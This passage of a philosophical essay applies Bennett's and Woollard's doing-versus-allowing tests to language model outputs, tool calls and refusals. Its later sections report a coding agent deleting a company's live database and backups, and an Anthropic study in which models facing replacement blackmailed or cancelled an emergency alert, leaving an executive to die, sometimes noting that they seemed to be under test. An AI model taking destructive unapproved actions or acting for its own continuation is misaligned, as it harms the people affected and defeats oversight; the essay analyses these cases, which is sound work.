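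Woollard thinks Bennett's test does need more than he has given it. Ordinary descriptions of movement involve space and time in different ways, so we can't say whether "he walks northwards" is more or less specific than "he moves his left leg forward at 1 cm a second". Even similar descriptions can give contradictory results. "He moves his head straight up" and "he moves his head straight down" seem equally specific, so they should get equal shares of the possible movements. But there may be many more ways of moving that lower his head than ways that raise it, and a more detailed description would then give the second a larger share.

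We might try to avoid this by writing every description in a standard form that gives a range of values for each dimension of movement at each moment. But a few dozen such descriptions are unlikely to cover all the ways of moving a rock, and nobody can write out the standard form of "trying to move it and missing" to check that it is exactly as specific as the original. Woollard also considers pairing single, absolutely specific movements. These are certainly equally specific, but there are infinitely many of them, so pairing them proves nothing about size. For example, we can pair every number on an endless line with a number between 0 and 1, although the line is much longer.

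Bennett's own example of a drifting object has a similar problem. Suppose we specify the object's velocity by its eastward and northward speeds, and count equal ranges of those speeds as equal in size. The second description then takes up 40 per cent more room than the first, because the same range of angles covers a larger area of possible velocities at 7 miles an hour than at 5. Both ways of specifying velocity use ordinary units of space and time, and Bennett's rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

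### Covering the square with small balls

Woollard's replacement starts from muscles. She numbers all the muscles a person can control directly, and for each muscle *n* she writes a function *fₙ*(*t*) that gives how much longer or shorter it is at time *t* than when the movement began. If a biceps starts at 8 units and has contracted to 4 after five seconds, its value at that point is −4. A whole movement *f* is the list of these functions for all the muscles. The distance between two movements *f* and *g* is

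d(f, g) = √( Σₙ ∫ (fₙ(t) − gₙ(t))² dt )

where the sum runs over the muscles and the integral over the time the movement takes. Two movements are close together if each muscle has nearly the same length in both for nearly all of that time.

Once we have a distance between movements, we can compare the sizes of regions by covering them. If we cover two patches of floor with coins of one size, the larger patch needs more coins, at least if the coins are small. Woollard covers regions of movements with *r-balls*, each containing every movement less than a distance *r* from some central movement. She writes M_r(S) for the smallest number of r-balls that cover a region *S*, and counts S₁ as larger than S₂ if M_r(S₁) is greater than M_r(S₂) for every *r* below some threshold. She also proves that a finite number of r-balls is always enough, using the fact that muscles take time to change length.

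This gives her a sound version of the near-miss argument. She takes every kick that would move the rock into the vehicle's path and reduces the extension of certain leg muscles by the same amount, so that each kick stops just short of the rock. Woollard calls this kind of change *rigid* because it preserves the distances between the kicks. The failed kicks therefore need exactly as many balls as the successful ones. They are only a small part of what John could do without interposing the rock, so that whole set is larger than the set of successful kicks.

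Woollard doesn't think anyone does these calculations before deciding whether John pushed the vehicle. A dog can catch a ball without knowing any physics, and she thinks we judge what most movements would do in much the same way.

Her definition determines which of two regions is larger, but not by how much. That is enough for her wording of the test, which uses "most", but Bennett's requires an extremely uneven split. We could try to measure how uneven the split is by dividing M_r(S) by the number of balls needed for the whole square and finding the ratio's limit as *r* shrinks. She doesn't show that the ratio converges for human movements.

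### Why counting works for strings

For a language model with a length limit, the ratio does settle down, and we can say exactly where, because there are only finitely many strings. We can use any distance between strings, such as the number of positions where their tokens differ, after filling the empty positions in the shorter string with the end marker.

Because there are finitely many strings, there is a smallest distance between two different ones. Call it δ. In the example, δ is 1, because two different strings must differ in at least one position. Now let *r* be δ or less. A ball of that radius around a string contains only that string, because every other string is at least δ away. Covering a region *S* therefore takes one ball for each string in it:

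M_r(S) = the number of strings in S, for every r ≤ δ

S₁ is larger than S₂ on Woollard's definition exactly when S₁ contains more strings. The ratio is the number of strings in *S* divided by the number in the whole output space. Her measure is then the *string count*, which gives every string equal weight.

So Bennett's 1995 idea of measuring options by counting them, which is doubtful for bodies, works for language models.

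The proof works for any distance we choose, which is convenient but a little worrying. Woollard needed a distance because it determines how large a region is in a continuous space, but for strings the choice makes no difference. We could place two sentences close together because they differ only by a comma, and a third far away because it is about a different subject. Using small balls, we would still count each sentence as one string.

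### A wrong dose under three measures

A woman who looks after her father asks a model how many of his tablets he should take each day. The right answer is two, and four would put him in hospital. She will give him four if the first twenty tokens of the reply tell her to, and there are 10³⁰ ways to word that instruction in twenty tokens (roughly thirty choices at each position). If the reply opens in any other way, sensible or not, he comes to no harm. As before, the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per reply.

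By string count, whatever follows the opening makes no difference, because it multiplies the harmful and harmless strings equally. The share of outputs that put the father in hospital is

10³⁰ / 200,000²⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ / 10¹⁰⁶ = 10⁻⁷⁶

So the model's answer is a doing. It would still be one if there were a trillion times as many wordings, because their share of possible outputs would be only 10⁻⁶⁴.

Bennett's near-misses are easy to find here. Each harmful opening has about four million neighbours that differ from it in one token, and if the thirty choices at each position are independent, only about 600 of those are harmful. We can also construct an analogue of Woollard's rigid change. Suppose every harmful opening contains "four" where a correct one would contain "two". Swapping these two words throughout every string preserves the number of places in which any two strings differ. The swap turns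 each harmful opening into a distinct harmless one, so these harmless openings take up exactly as much space as the harmful ones. There are also other harmless strings, so harmless strings take up more space overall.

*Probability weighting* weights each string by the probability that the model would produce it. Suppose the probabilities of all the harmful openings add up to 0.001 for a careful model and 0.98 for a careless one. In practice we would estimate these totals by asking each model the question 10,000 times and counting the harmful replies, which would be about 10 for the careful model and 9,800 for the careless one.

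We could also count kinds of reply. The model might tell the woman to give four tablets, tell her to give two, send her to a pharmacist, or decline to answer. One of these four kinds of reply puts her father in hospital.

| Measure | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| String count | about 10⁻⁷⁶: doing | about 10⁻⁷⁶: doing |
| Probability weighting | 0.001: doing | 0.98: allowing |
| Kind of reply | 1/4: no verdict | 1/4: no verdict |

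These are the verdicts under Bennett's strict wording, if 0.98 counts as "nearly all". Under the looser wording, "most", one kind in four would also count as a doing.

### Why probability gives the wrong answer

Suppose both models write "Give him four tablets a day", and both women follow the advice. The careful model has put the father in hospital. But if outputs are weighted by probability, the careless one has merely allowed him to end up there, and only because it would almost always have given the same advice.

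If a developer trained the careful model badly, so that the probability of the harmful advice rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.98, the same sentence would count first as a doing, then have no verdict, and finally count as an allowing. The problem is reversed for good outcomes. When the careless model happens to say "two", it makes the father safe, because only 2 per cent of its outputs, weighted by probability, would have done that. The careful model merely allows him to stay safe, because it almost never gets the dose wrong.

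Nucleus sampling has the same fault, and measuring "most" by probability fails for people too. If John had been 98 per cent likely to push the vehicle off the cliff, then by this measure he would merely have allowed it to fall.

There is still an argument for using probability. Bennett's basic idea was that we learn very little from a negative fact, and the standard measure of how much we learn from an event is how improbable it was. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, where one bit is what we learn from a fair coin toss. The harmful advice carries about 10 bits if it comes from the careful model and 0.03 if it comes from the careless one. Someone who knows the careless model well therefore learns almost nothing from hearing that it recommended four tablets.

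But someone who knows only which strings the model could have produced learns roughly 252 bits from the output. That seems to be the kind of information Bennett's test needs, since the test compares what the model produced with what it could have produced. This comparison doesn't depend on how well we can predict the model.

In 1993, Bennett considered both probability and difficulty as measures, and thought difficulty looked better. He says he couldn't make either work, but doesn't say why. The printed article makes both versions "inversely proportional", so a statement takes up less room the more probable it is, or the more difficult it would be to make true. This makes sense for difficulty, but looks like a slip for probability. "She moves an arm" is at least as probable as "she moves her left arm", and has to take up at least as much room, because it includes every movement the narrower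 statement does. He presumably meant that more probable statements take up more room, which is how probability weighting works here.

It is unclear what difficulty would mean for a language model. Each token takes about the same amount of computing, so writing "four" is no harder than writing "two". If we instead call something difficult for a model when the model rarely succeeds at it, then the right answer is difficult for the careless model. The right answer therefore takes up little of the space of possible outputs, and we again conclude that the model allowed the harm.

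A more promising repair takes the probabilities from a different model. If this reference model assigns the harmful advice a probability of 0.001, giving that advice is a doing for both the careful and the careless model. This would also stop gibberish from filling nearly the whole square, because a decent reference model would assign it very little probability. But the result then depends on which reference model we choose. If its developers trained it on a misprinted leaflet that says "four", it might assign the harmful advice a probability of 0.98, and giving that advice would count as merely allowing harm, even for the careful model. If we choose the reference model because it behaves well, we put a standard of good conduct into the definition, which Bennett wanted to avoid.

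### Three stories about money for a village

Bennett also considered measuring a person's options by kind. Three stories from his 1993 article, each about an African village in need, show why he was tempted to.

- **Suit.** He brings a lawsuit that deprives the village of a thousand dollars it would otherwise have had.
- **Cancel.** His accountant wrongly thinks he is supposed to sign away a thousand of Bennett's dollars to the village, and Bennett tells him not to.
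- **Nohelp.** He could give the village a thousand dollars and doesn't.

Bennett's test counts Suit and Cancel as doings, because only a few kinds of movement of the pen or larynx would bring about either result. It counts Nohelp as an allowing, because nearly any movement the agent might make would leave the money where it is. But Cancel and Nohelp can easily seem like two ways of not giving money to the village. It would then be odd to separate them just because one requires a phone call.

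Bennett had told longer versions in 1980. In them, a dam is about to cut off the village's water, and a well would cost him a tenth of his income until he retires. He made the lawsuit story and the story without help match in every respect that might matter morally, so that people could judge whether the difference between doing and allowing mattered. He then turned to the accountant case, where he assumed nobody would see any moral difference between stopping the accountant and simply not sending the money. This supported his view that doing is no worse than allowing, but so easily that he suspected he had missed the point. By 1983, he was wondering whether his test captured the distinction people had in mind at all.

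In the 1980 lectures, Bennett suggests how someone might group Cancel with Nohelp. Instead of the agent's possible movements, the square could contain the things he might do with the money, such as buying bonds, building a swimming pool, donating it to Oxfam, or giving it to the village. If each of these gets equal room, not giving to the village takes up most of the square, whether or not the agent has to phone anyone. Bennett found this natural, but couldn't say what made each use a single kind of conduct without relying on moral judgements he had already made. In 1993 he added that the new square was tailored to these stories, and that he couldn't see how to generalise it.

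Another problem, which he doesn't mention, is that five uses out of six is a majority but not "nearly all". To make Cancel an allowing on his strict wording, he would have to split the uses more finely, perhaps by listing every company whose bonds the money could buy. If he instead merged them into "keep the money in the family" and "give it away", giving it away would take up half the square, and the village would be only part of that half.

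Woollard reaches the same verdict on the accountant without measuring uses of money. She says Bennett merely allows the harm because the money belongs to him. She would say the same if the interest from his account had been feeding the villagers for more than a year before he withdrew the money. If the money had belonged to the villagers, taking it would have been doing harm.

That is a plausible account of why Cancel seems so much like Nohelp. Bennett would have resisted it, because ownership involves rights and he preferred to keep rights out of the foundations of moral philosophy. It also doesn't apply to the tablets case, because the model that outputs "four" isn't withdrawing something of its own that was keeping the father safe.

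The four kinds of reply in the tablet case have the same weakness as the six uses of money and the message filter's labels. If we split "four tablets" into "four at once" and "four through the day", two of the five kinds are harmful. If we instead add "one tablet", "three tablets" and "ask your doctor" as harmless kinds, only one of the seven is harmful.

### Grouping strings by meaning

A better way to form kinds is to group strings that mean the same thing, tested by whether each implies the other. "Give him four tablets a day" and "He should have four tablets daily" pass this test, at least as answers to this question. "Give him four tablets a day with water" doesn't belong with the first sentence, because it implies that sentence but isn't implied by it.

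Woollard's measure can be made to count meanings instead of strings. We want strings with the same meaning to be at distance zero from each other, but her definition allows a distance of zero only between a movement and itself. We therefore merge all strings with the same meaning into a single point. There are still finitely many points, so a small enough ball around any point contains only that point, and the measure counts each meaning once.

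Machine-learning researchers already group text by meaning to estimate how uncertain a model is. They draw several answers to the same question and put two answers in the same group if a second model judges that each follows from the other. If a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Rome", the first two answers form one group and "Rome" forms another. They then add up the probability in each group and calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups. This quantity, called semantic entropy, is higher when the answers vary in meaning, but not when they vary only in wording.

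The method suits that purpose, but the groups it finds depend on what the model tends to say. If we drew ten answers from the careful model, 99 times in 100 none of them would recommend four tablets. If we drew ten from the careless model, about 82 times in 100 all of them would, and there would be only one group. If we treated each group as one of the model's options, the careless model would then seem to have no alternative to causing harm. To avoid this, we would have to list the possible meanings without relying on what the model we want to classify tends to say.

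When a second model compares meanings one pair at a time, small differences can also add up, which doesn't happen with real equivalence of meaning. The model might label "four a day" as the same as "about four a day", "about four" as the same as "three to five", and so on. If all neighbouring pairs are at distance zero, Woollard's rules for distance put the two ends of the chain at distance zero too, so "four" and "two" could eventually be in the same group.

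Counting outputs by meaning also requires a way to count gibberish. Most possible strings are meaningless, so treating each one as its own meaning would give almost the same total as counting strings. Treating them all as one meaning would reduce most of the output space to a single item, but it seems better because meaningless strings don't differ in meaning.

Strings with the same meaning can also have different effects. The woman can follow "give him four tablets" in English but not in Latin. If we put both sentences in the same group, that group contains both a harmful string and a harmless one, and the harmful and harmless shares can then add up to more than one. We could split such groups by their effects on her, but we would have to do it before counting, and a fair rule would have to split the harmless groups in the same way as the harmful ones.

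Even so, a strict count of meanings would probably make the wrong dose a doing, as the string count does. People can say a huge number of different things in twenty tokens, and very few of them recommend four tablets a day. The four kinds didn't settle the question because they left out almost everything else the model could have said, including every sentence about other subjects. However, we can calculate only the string count with any confidence.

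### Replies that are too long

The string count has its own weakness, similar to the one in Pruss's objection about moving at more than half his top speed. He treats movement as two-dimensional because people can't fly, so velocities above half his top speed take up three quarters of the space. In three dimensions they would take up seven eighths.

Whether this is a problem for Bennett depends on how we measure the space of velocities. If we give equal room to equal margins of direction and speed, as he did with the drifting object, the fast velocities take up exactly half the space and his test yields no result. Pruss measures by area instead, which gives the fast velocities three quarters of the space, still not "nearly all". But their share grows with the number of dimensions. If we tracked ten independent quantities instead of two, and their possible values filled a ball, the slow half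 of the range would take up only (1/2)¹⁰ of the ball, or less than a thousandth. Human bodies can move in a great many independent ways, so Bennett's stricter wording may not avoid the problem.

For language models, the problem is length. Suppose a model answers questions over a ship's radio, and nobody else can use the channel while it is sending. If the reply runs past 50 tokens, a distress call won't get through. The model sends 80 tokens about the weather and a boat sinks. By string count, the share of outputs that would have blocked the call is

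1 − 1/200,000⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 10⁻²⁶⁵

because almost every string is close to the length limit. So the model merely allowed the call to fail, by a margin that satisfies any reading of "nearly all". Stopping after "Rain later" would have been the doing. This seems wrong, since the model blocked the channel by talking.

Counting meanings doesn't help, because longer texts can express far more meanings than shorter ones. If we instead give each possible length equal weight, about half the lengths block the call, so the test gives no verdict. Weighting outputs by their probability gives the right answer for a model that usually replies briefly, but it gives a long-winded model the same undeserved excuse that the careless model got with the tablets.

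We may be able to combine these measures. Bennett wondered whether we might use specificity, probability and difficulty together to sort facts about behaviour, or different measures in different contexts, but he called this idle speculation and couldn't develop it. Until someone does, the string count seems the best choice when the harm depends on what a reply contains. It gives the same verdict on the same sentence for the careful and careless models, and it doesn't require us to decide what counts as a kind of reply. We shouldn't trust it when the harm comes from the length of a reply.

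## Are harmful texts and tool calls classed as doings?

Most harmful outputs do damage through their content, not their length, so the string count should suit them. It does in ordinary cases, by a wide enough margin that rough numbers will do.

### Instructions that a reader follows

A man asks a model how to clear a blocked drain, and it outputs advice to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. He mixes them in a closed bathroom and collapses. Suppose the advice takes 60 tokens, and at each position 50 of the 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would serve equally well. Then there are about 10¹⁰² ways to word the advice, but they make up only (50/200,000)⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁶, of all 60-token strings.

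Misspelt advice can be just as dangerous. Suppose the man could still work out what to do if any *k* of the 60 tokens were wrong. The share of harmful strings is then at most

C(60, k) × (1/4,000)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which tokens are wrong. With six wrong tokens the share is about 10⁻¹⁸⁷. With thirty, when half the advice is garbage, it is still only about 10⁻⁹¹. The advice could also appear anywhere in a longer reply, but a reply of 1,000 tokens has only 941 places where a 60-token passage could start, so this raises the share less than a thousandfold. However generously we count, giving the advice is a doing.

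Not everyone who reads such advice will follow it. Bennett imagines opening the gate at a railway crossing, which raises someone's chance of being hit by a train from 0 to 10 per cent. If a train then hits her, he is positively relevant to her death, although he hasn't killed her. In the same way, a model can be positively relevant to a poisoning even if only one reader in ten would have taken its advice.

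Bennett's 1980 definition fits less well if the man might have mixed the products anyway. It covers conduct that raises the chance of an upshot from zero or raises it to certainty, and advice that raises the chance from 5 per cent to 40 per cent does neither. The natural extension is to ask how many of the model's possible outputs would have raised the chance by at least that much. Very few would have, so the advice still counts as a doing.

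### A call that deletes a file

Suppose a model needs ten tokens to call a tool that deletes payroll.xlsx, and the software accepts 1,000 versions of the call because it ignores differences such as extra spaces. There are about 10⁵³ strings of ten tokens, so the share that deletes the file is about 10⁻⁵⁰.

Typing errors usually matter more in a tool call than in text written for people. A reader can understand a misspelt word, but a call to delete "payrol.xlsx" will normally produce an error message, or delete a different file if one has that name. For each successful call, there are therefore many slightly different calls that would not have had the same effect, and these are near-misses of the kind Bennett used in his argument about the rock.

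Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, a model that does programming work through tool calls, did this with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the call deleted a storage volume that held both the data and the backups, and there was no confirmation step.

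Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy and hadn't checked. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and most of the public details come from the company's founder, but the result of Bennett's test depends on neither. Very few of the strings the agent could have produced would have deleted that volume, so deleting it was a doing, and the agent's mistake is at most an excuse. The missing confirmation step is part of the surroundings, like the steepness of the slope in Push.

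### Cancelling an emergency alert

A tool call can also cause harm by removing a protection. The best-known example comes from a study of *agentic misalignment* that Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. In agentic misalignment, a model chooses harmful means to its goals without being asked to cause harm.

Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* describes the scenario, in which researchers told a model to promote a fictional company's interests and gave it control over emergency alerts. The model could cancel an alert during a drill or after a false alarm, but its instructions expressly forbade misusing this power. An executive then became trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels, which set off an alert.

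*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, in a study of 16 models from several developers, most acted in ways that led to an executive's death when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. The 96 per cent in the title is the highest rate of blackmail, which the researchers measured in a different scenario.

The researchers called the set-up "extremely contrived" and said that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. They also thought that putting the important facts so close together might have encouraged the models to use all of them, by suggesting that each was there to be used.

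No independent group seems to have rerun the alert scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, reran the study's blackmail and espionage scenarios and found no harmful tool calls in 48 attempts. It concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

Anthropic later reported that it reduced the rate of agentic misalignment to zero by training a model on a small set of conversations in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas. The Jerusalem Post reports perfect scores for Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards. But Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), shows that the company withheld the full results of a set of tests that included an attempted murder. The model had often said that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to show what it would do in a similar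 real situation. We therefore don't know how often a current model would cancel the alert if it believed the emergency was real.

Cancelling the alert is a doing under Bennett's test, just as kicking away the rock is in Kick, because only a tiny share of the strings the model could have produced would have cancelled it. If the model had produced gibberish, an essay about gardening or nothing at all, the alert would have stayed active and help would have come. The result doesn't depend on how often models cancel the alert.

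People have described this call in different ways. Nolan writes that models "allowed fictional deaths" but also that the researchers gave them the chance to kill the executive. The Live Science headline uses "let you die". This overlap between killing and letting die made Bennett give up the ordinary vocabulary. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) says that the agent chose a lethal action "by not reporting the emergency". Not reporting an emergency would be an allowing, because nearly all strings would leave it unreported. But that is a different situation, in which help comes only if the model calls for it.

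Other philosophers would classify the cancelled alert differently. Samuel Rickless treats every removal of a barrier to an existing threat as a way of allowing harm, so on his view the model allowed the executive to die. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put such cases in a separate category. They hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid causing harm in these cases than in cases of allowing, but less than in cases of doing.

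According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan holds that someone who removes a protection merely allows the harm if she provided the protection herself and it either needs more from her or hasn't yet started to work. The model didn't provide the alert, so McMahan would agree with Bennett that cancelling it was a doing. If the model had raised the alert itself and withdrawn it before anyone set out, McMahan would call the withdrawal an allowing. Bennett would still call it a doing, because hardly any other output would have stopped the rescue at that point.

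One reason to side with Bennett is that removing barriers is a very common way of doing things. Jonathan Schaffer points out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing something that was holding part of the mechanism back. Deleting a file often works similarly. Many systems leave the data in place at first and mark its space as free, which removes the only thing that stopped other programs from writing over it. If removing a barrier were always a way of allowing harm, a model that deleted payroll.xlsx might merely have allowed the data to disappear.

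Rickless could reply that deleting data starts a new threat, since he treats some apparent cases of removing a barrier that way, such as a hangman opening the trap door under a man with a noose around his neck. This reply may not work for deletion, because the programs that will overwrite the data may already be running.

### This file or some file

Bennett's test classifies conduct in relation to an upshot, so the verdict can depend on which upshot we choose. Suppose an operator restricts a model to one valid tool call per turn. One tool deletes a file and accepts any of a million file names. Four other tools, such as one that gives the time, take no arguments. The model can make 1,000,004 different calls, and it chooses to delete payroll.xlsx.

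Only about one in a million of the calls the model could have made would have removed payroll.xlsx, so the model's part in the loss of that file is a doing. But 99.9996 per cent of those calls would have removed some file, so if the upshot is that at least one file disappears, the model merely allowed it.

These verdicts concern different upshots, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they are very odd together. If payroll.xlsx has disappeared, then at least one file has disappeared, and the model didn't need to do anything further to make that true.

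The oddity matters little when the owner cares about a particular file. But suppose a court has ordered the company to keep every file. Deleting any one of them would then break the order, and by Bennett's test the model merely allowed the company to break it. This is wrong, because the model broke the order by deleting a file.

Woollard's version of the test depends on how many outputs would have made the relevant fact true. It gives the right answer if the relevant fact is that the model deleted payroll.xlsx. But Woollard leaves unnecessary detail out of the relevant fact. In Push, she says, we would not say that the vehicle smashed because Agent pushed it with his right hand. By the same standard, the relevant fact here is only that the model deleted a file, because the company would have broken the order whichever file it was. Since 99.9996 per cent of the calls would also have deleted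 a file, this version of the test classes the deletion as an omission too.

The result also depends on which other tools the operator has connected, even if the model never uses them.

| Tools available besides deletion | Calls that delete some file | Calls that delete payroll.xlsx |
|---|---|---|
| Four with no arguments | 99.9996% | about 1 in a million |
| The same four, and one that reads any of the million files | about 50% | about 1 in 2 million |
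| The same four, and one that searches the web for any text of up to 100 tokens | about 10⁻⁵²⁴ | about 10⁻⁵³⁰ |

Adding the search tool turns an allowing into a doing, although deleting a file has exactly the same effect as before.

We can avoid this by counting every string of tokens instead of only the valid calls, as we did for the message filter. If the software ignores invalid strings, almost none of the possible strings delete anything, so deleting a file is a doing however we describe the upshot. As before, this means counting strings that the operator's restrictions would have kept the model from producing.

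### One token anywhere in a long output

Only a tiny share of possible replies contain the drain advice, even if it can appear anywhere in a reply, because 60 tokens in a row have to be roughly right. A shorter trigger can take up a larger share.

Suppose a program that controls the heating in a greenhouse reads a log that a model writes. The program turns the heating off if the token "HALT" appears anywhere in the log. One night the model uses "HALT" in a note about a delivery, and the plants freeze. If the model has *N* tokens to choose from and the log is *n* tokens long, the share of possible logs that contain "HALT" at least once is

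1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/N)

With *N* = 200,000, the results are as follows.

| Length of the log in tokens | Share that contains "HALT" | Bennett's wording | "Most" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | Doing | Doing |
| 100,000 | 39% | No verdict | Doing |
| 300,000 | 78% | No verdict | Allowing |
| 1,000,000 | 99.3% | Allowing | Allowing |

In every row the model turns off the heating by writing "HALT". This counts as a doing if the log is short. If the log is very long, the model merely allows the heating to go off, because a random log of that length would almost certainly have contained "HALT" too.

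Bennett's argument from near-misses fails here. If a log contains "HALT" once, we can make it harmless by replacing that token with any of the other 199,999 in the vocabulary. But we can make a harmless log of 300,000 tokens harmful by replacing any one of them with "HALT". A harmless log therefore has more harmful neighbours than a log with one "HALT" has harmless ones.

Few real triggers are as simple as this. If the program responded only to two particular tokens in a row, the log would have to be about 28 billion tokens long before half the possible logs contained them. But a program that responds to any of 1,000 different tokens, such as software that locks a customer's account whenever a reply contains a word from a long list, causes the same problem at much shorter lengths. A random output of 100 tokens has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, and an output of 300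 tokens has a 78 per cent chance.

Woollard's version of the test doesn't help with the greenhouse case. The heating went off because the model wrote "HALT" somewhere in the log, and 99.3 per cent of million-token logs would contain "HALT". Specifying that it was at position 512,044 would narrow this to one log in 200,000, but the exact position is an unnecessary detail, like which hand pushed the vehicle.

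We could also make the upshot more specific by including the time. Suppose the program read each token as the model wrote it, and the heating went off at 3.14 in the morning. Very few of the logs the model could have written would have turned it off at that moment, so the model's part in the heating going off at 3.14 is a doing. This is a good answer if the time matters, for example because a gardener was about to move the plants. If the plants would have died whenever the heating went off that night, the exact time seems to have little to do with the owner's loss.

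### When another system would have caused the same harm

Bennett had made the same move in correspondence with Frances Howard-Snyder about her two assassins, Sassan and his backup Baxter. He suggested treating the upshot as Victor's death at that particular moment. She answered with a version in which Baxter's bullet would kill Victor at the same moment. In it, Victor is exposed for only a fraction of a second, and Baxter is closer to him than Sassan is, so Baxter can wait to see whether Sassan fires.

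Howard-Snyder also considers describing the upshot as Victor's death from *this bullet*. But we could give Baxter a switch that fires Sassan's gun if Sassan doesn't pull the trigger, so that the same bullet would kill Victor either way. Describing the upshot as Victor's being killed *by Sassan* would assume what Bennett's test is supposed to establish.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that Bennett can't say Victor would have died "a different death" if Baxter had shot him. That phrase treats the death as an event, but Bennett's account is about facts.

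This kind of backup is easy to arrange in software. Suppose the man with the blocked drain uses an app that runs two copies of the same model. If the first copy's reply doesn't contain the dangerous advice, the app discards it and shows him the second copy's reply, which does. The first copy could prevent him from seeing the advice only by making a tool call that closes the app. Instead, it gives the advice, and he follows it.

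By Bennett's test, the first copy merely allowed the man to be poisoned, because nearly every string it could have produced would have led to the same poisoning. The result would be even worse if the copy had no way to close the app, because every string would then have led to the poisoning and the copy's advice would be irrelevant.

More specific upshots don't help here either. The app can hold every reply for ten seconds, so the advice appears at the same time whichever copy wrote it. The second copy can use the same settings and seed as the first, so it produces exactly the same words.

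Woollard's version solves this problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out, it doesn't require the upshot to have depended on the relevant fact. The man was poisoned because the first copy gave him the advice. If we use the numbers from the drain case, only a tiny share of the first copy's possible outputs would have made that fact true, so giving the advice was a doing. The second copy was ready to give the same advice, but this doesn't change how many of the first copy's outputs contain it.

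With software, we often don't need intuition to pick out the relevant fact, because we can check the app's records to see which copy wrote the words on the man's screen. This resembles the idea in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that doing harm involves physical forces running from the agent to the victim. For example, Sassan's bullet reaches Victor, while Baxter's stays in the gun.

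Tracing is harder when a model removes a protection. In the cancelled alert, nothing passes from the model to the executive, so we would have to trace the command to the alert system and then explain the death by the absence of a rescue. The earlier entry describes one version of the idea that permits this, and another that always counts removing a protection as allowing. We would need to settle the dispute about Kick before using tracing to choose the relevant fact in every case.

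A model's developer might say that a dangerous answer made no difference because the user could have found the same advice on another chatbot. Finding it elsewhere usually takes time, so Bennett can often reply that without the answer the user would have come to harm later. If the other chatbot would have given the same advice just as quickly, his original test would make the answer an allowing, while Woollard's version would still make it a doing. Howard-Snyder describes a similar case in which Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. She thinks it is clear that Franz killed the victim, and that Hans's availability does not make the killing any less wrong.

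## Are refusals classed as allowings?

Developers train models to refuse, and very few of the strings a model could produce are refusals. If there are 10³⁰ ways to word a refusal in the first twenty tokens, the same number we supposed for the wrong dose, refusals make up about 10⁻⁷⁶ of the output space. The wrong dose counted as a doing because its share was that small. Refusing may therefore seem to be a doing too, although most people would say that a model that declines to help is letting harm happen.

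### The missing leaflet

Suppose a man alone on a farm has swallowed a pesticide. He has the antidote but has lost the leaflet, so he asks a model how much to take. The model replies that it can't give dosing advice and that he should see a doctor. The nearest doctor is hours away, and the man dies. If the reply had stated the right dose, he would have taken it and lived.

"The model refused" is a positive fact, and in the man's situation it guarantees his death. But it contains more information than is needed to explain his death. He would also have died if the model had written a limerick or printed random characters. None of these replies gives the dose, so the relevant fact is that the model did not give the dose. Likewise, walking away in Stayback guarantees the smash but is not the weakest fact that does.

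By Bennett's test, the model allowed his death, because nearly every output would have made the relevant fact true. Suppose there are 10³⁰ ways to state the dose in twenty tokens, and the statement can begin at any of 81 places in a 100-token reply. Then fewer than one string in 10⁷⁴ would save him. Even if he would act on the words "two vials" (two tokens) surrounded by nonsense, only about one string in 400 million contains them.

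In 1993, Bennett discussed the philosopher Donald Davidson's remark that we often seem to count a person's omissions among the things he does, even though he doesn't do them. Bennett answered that an omission *is* something a person does, and that we describe it by stating a negative fact about his behaviour. The same goes for refusing, so the model did something when it refused, but the man still died because of a negative fact about its output.

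A refusal is therefore a doing or an allowing only relative to a particular upshot. The reply that allowed the man's death also made the words "see a doctor" appear on his screen, since hardly any other string would have put them there. If the developer runs a program that counts refusals, the reply also made that count go up by one.

### Random text as the standard of comparison

If every string counts equally, the share of outputs that lead to an upshot is also the probability that a random string would lead to it. This means that, by string count, a model allows roughly what random text would also have brought about. We are therefore comparing every other model with UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary program that picks every token at random. The model that refused the farmer left him in the same position as UNIFORM would have.

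Including random text is less strange than it sounds, because Bennett also counts movements that nobody would bother to make, and these are most of the points in a person's behaviour space. Random text contains almost no help, so it shows roughly what would have happened to the man if nothing useful had reached him. We can also use it without deciding how a good assistant behaves.

But nobody who asks a chatbot for a dose expects random text, so a more natural standard might be what a competent assistant would have said. If such an assistant would nearly always have given the farmer the dose, very few of its replies would have led to his death, and refusing would be a doing. However, calling an assistant "competent" assumes a view about what assistants ought to do. The same problem arises with the houseplant, which a man kills or merely lets die depending on whether watering it was his job.

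Another possible standard is what would have happened if there had been no model. Bennett considers a similar proposal about people, that someone allows an upshot if it would have happened even if she had been absent. He objects that her absence might have changed the rest of the situation. Perhaps the fool who started the car rolling did so only because he saw her standing there. The farmer's case could raise a similar problem, because without a chatbot on his phone he might have rung a poisons helpline straight away and lived. If so, the model didn't allow his death by the absence standard, however it worded its unhelpful reply.

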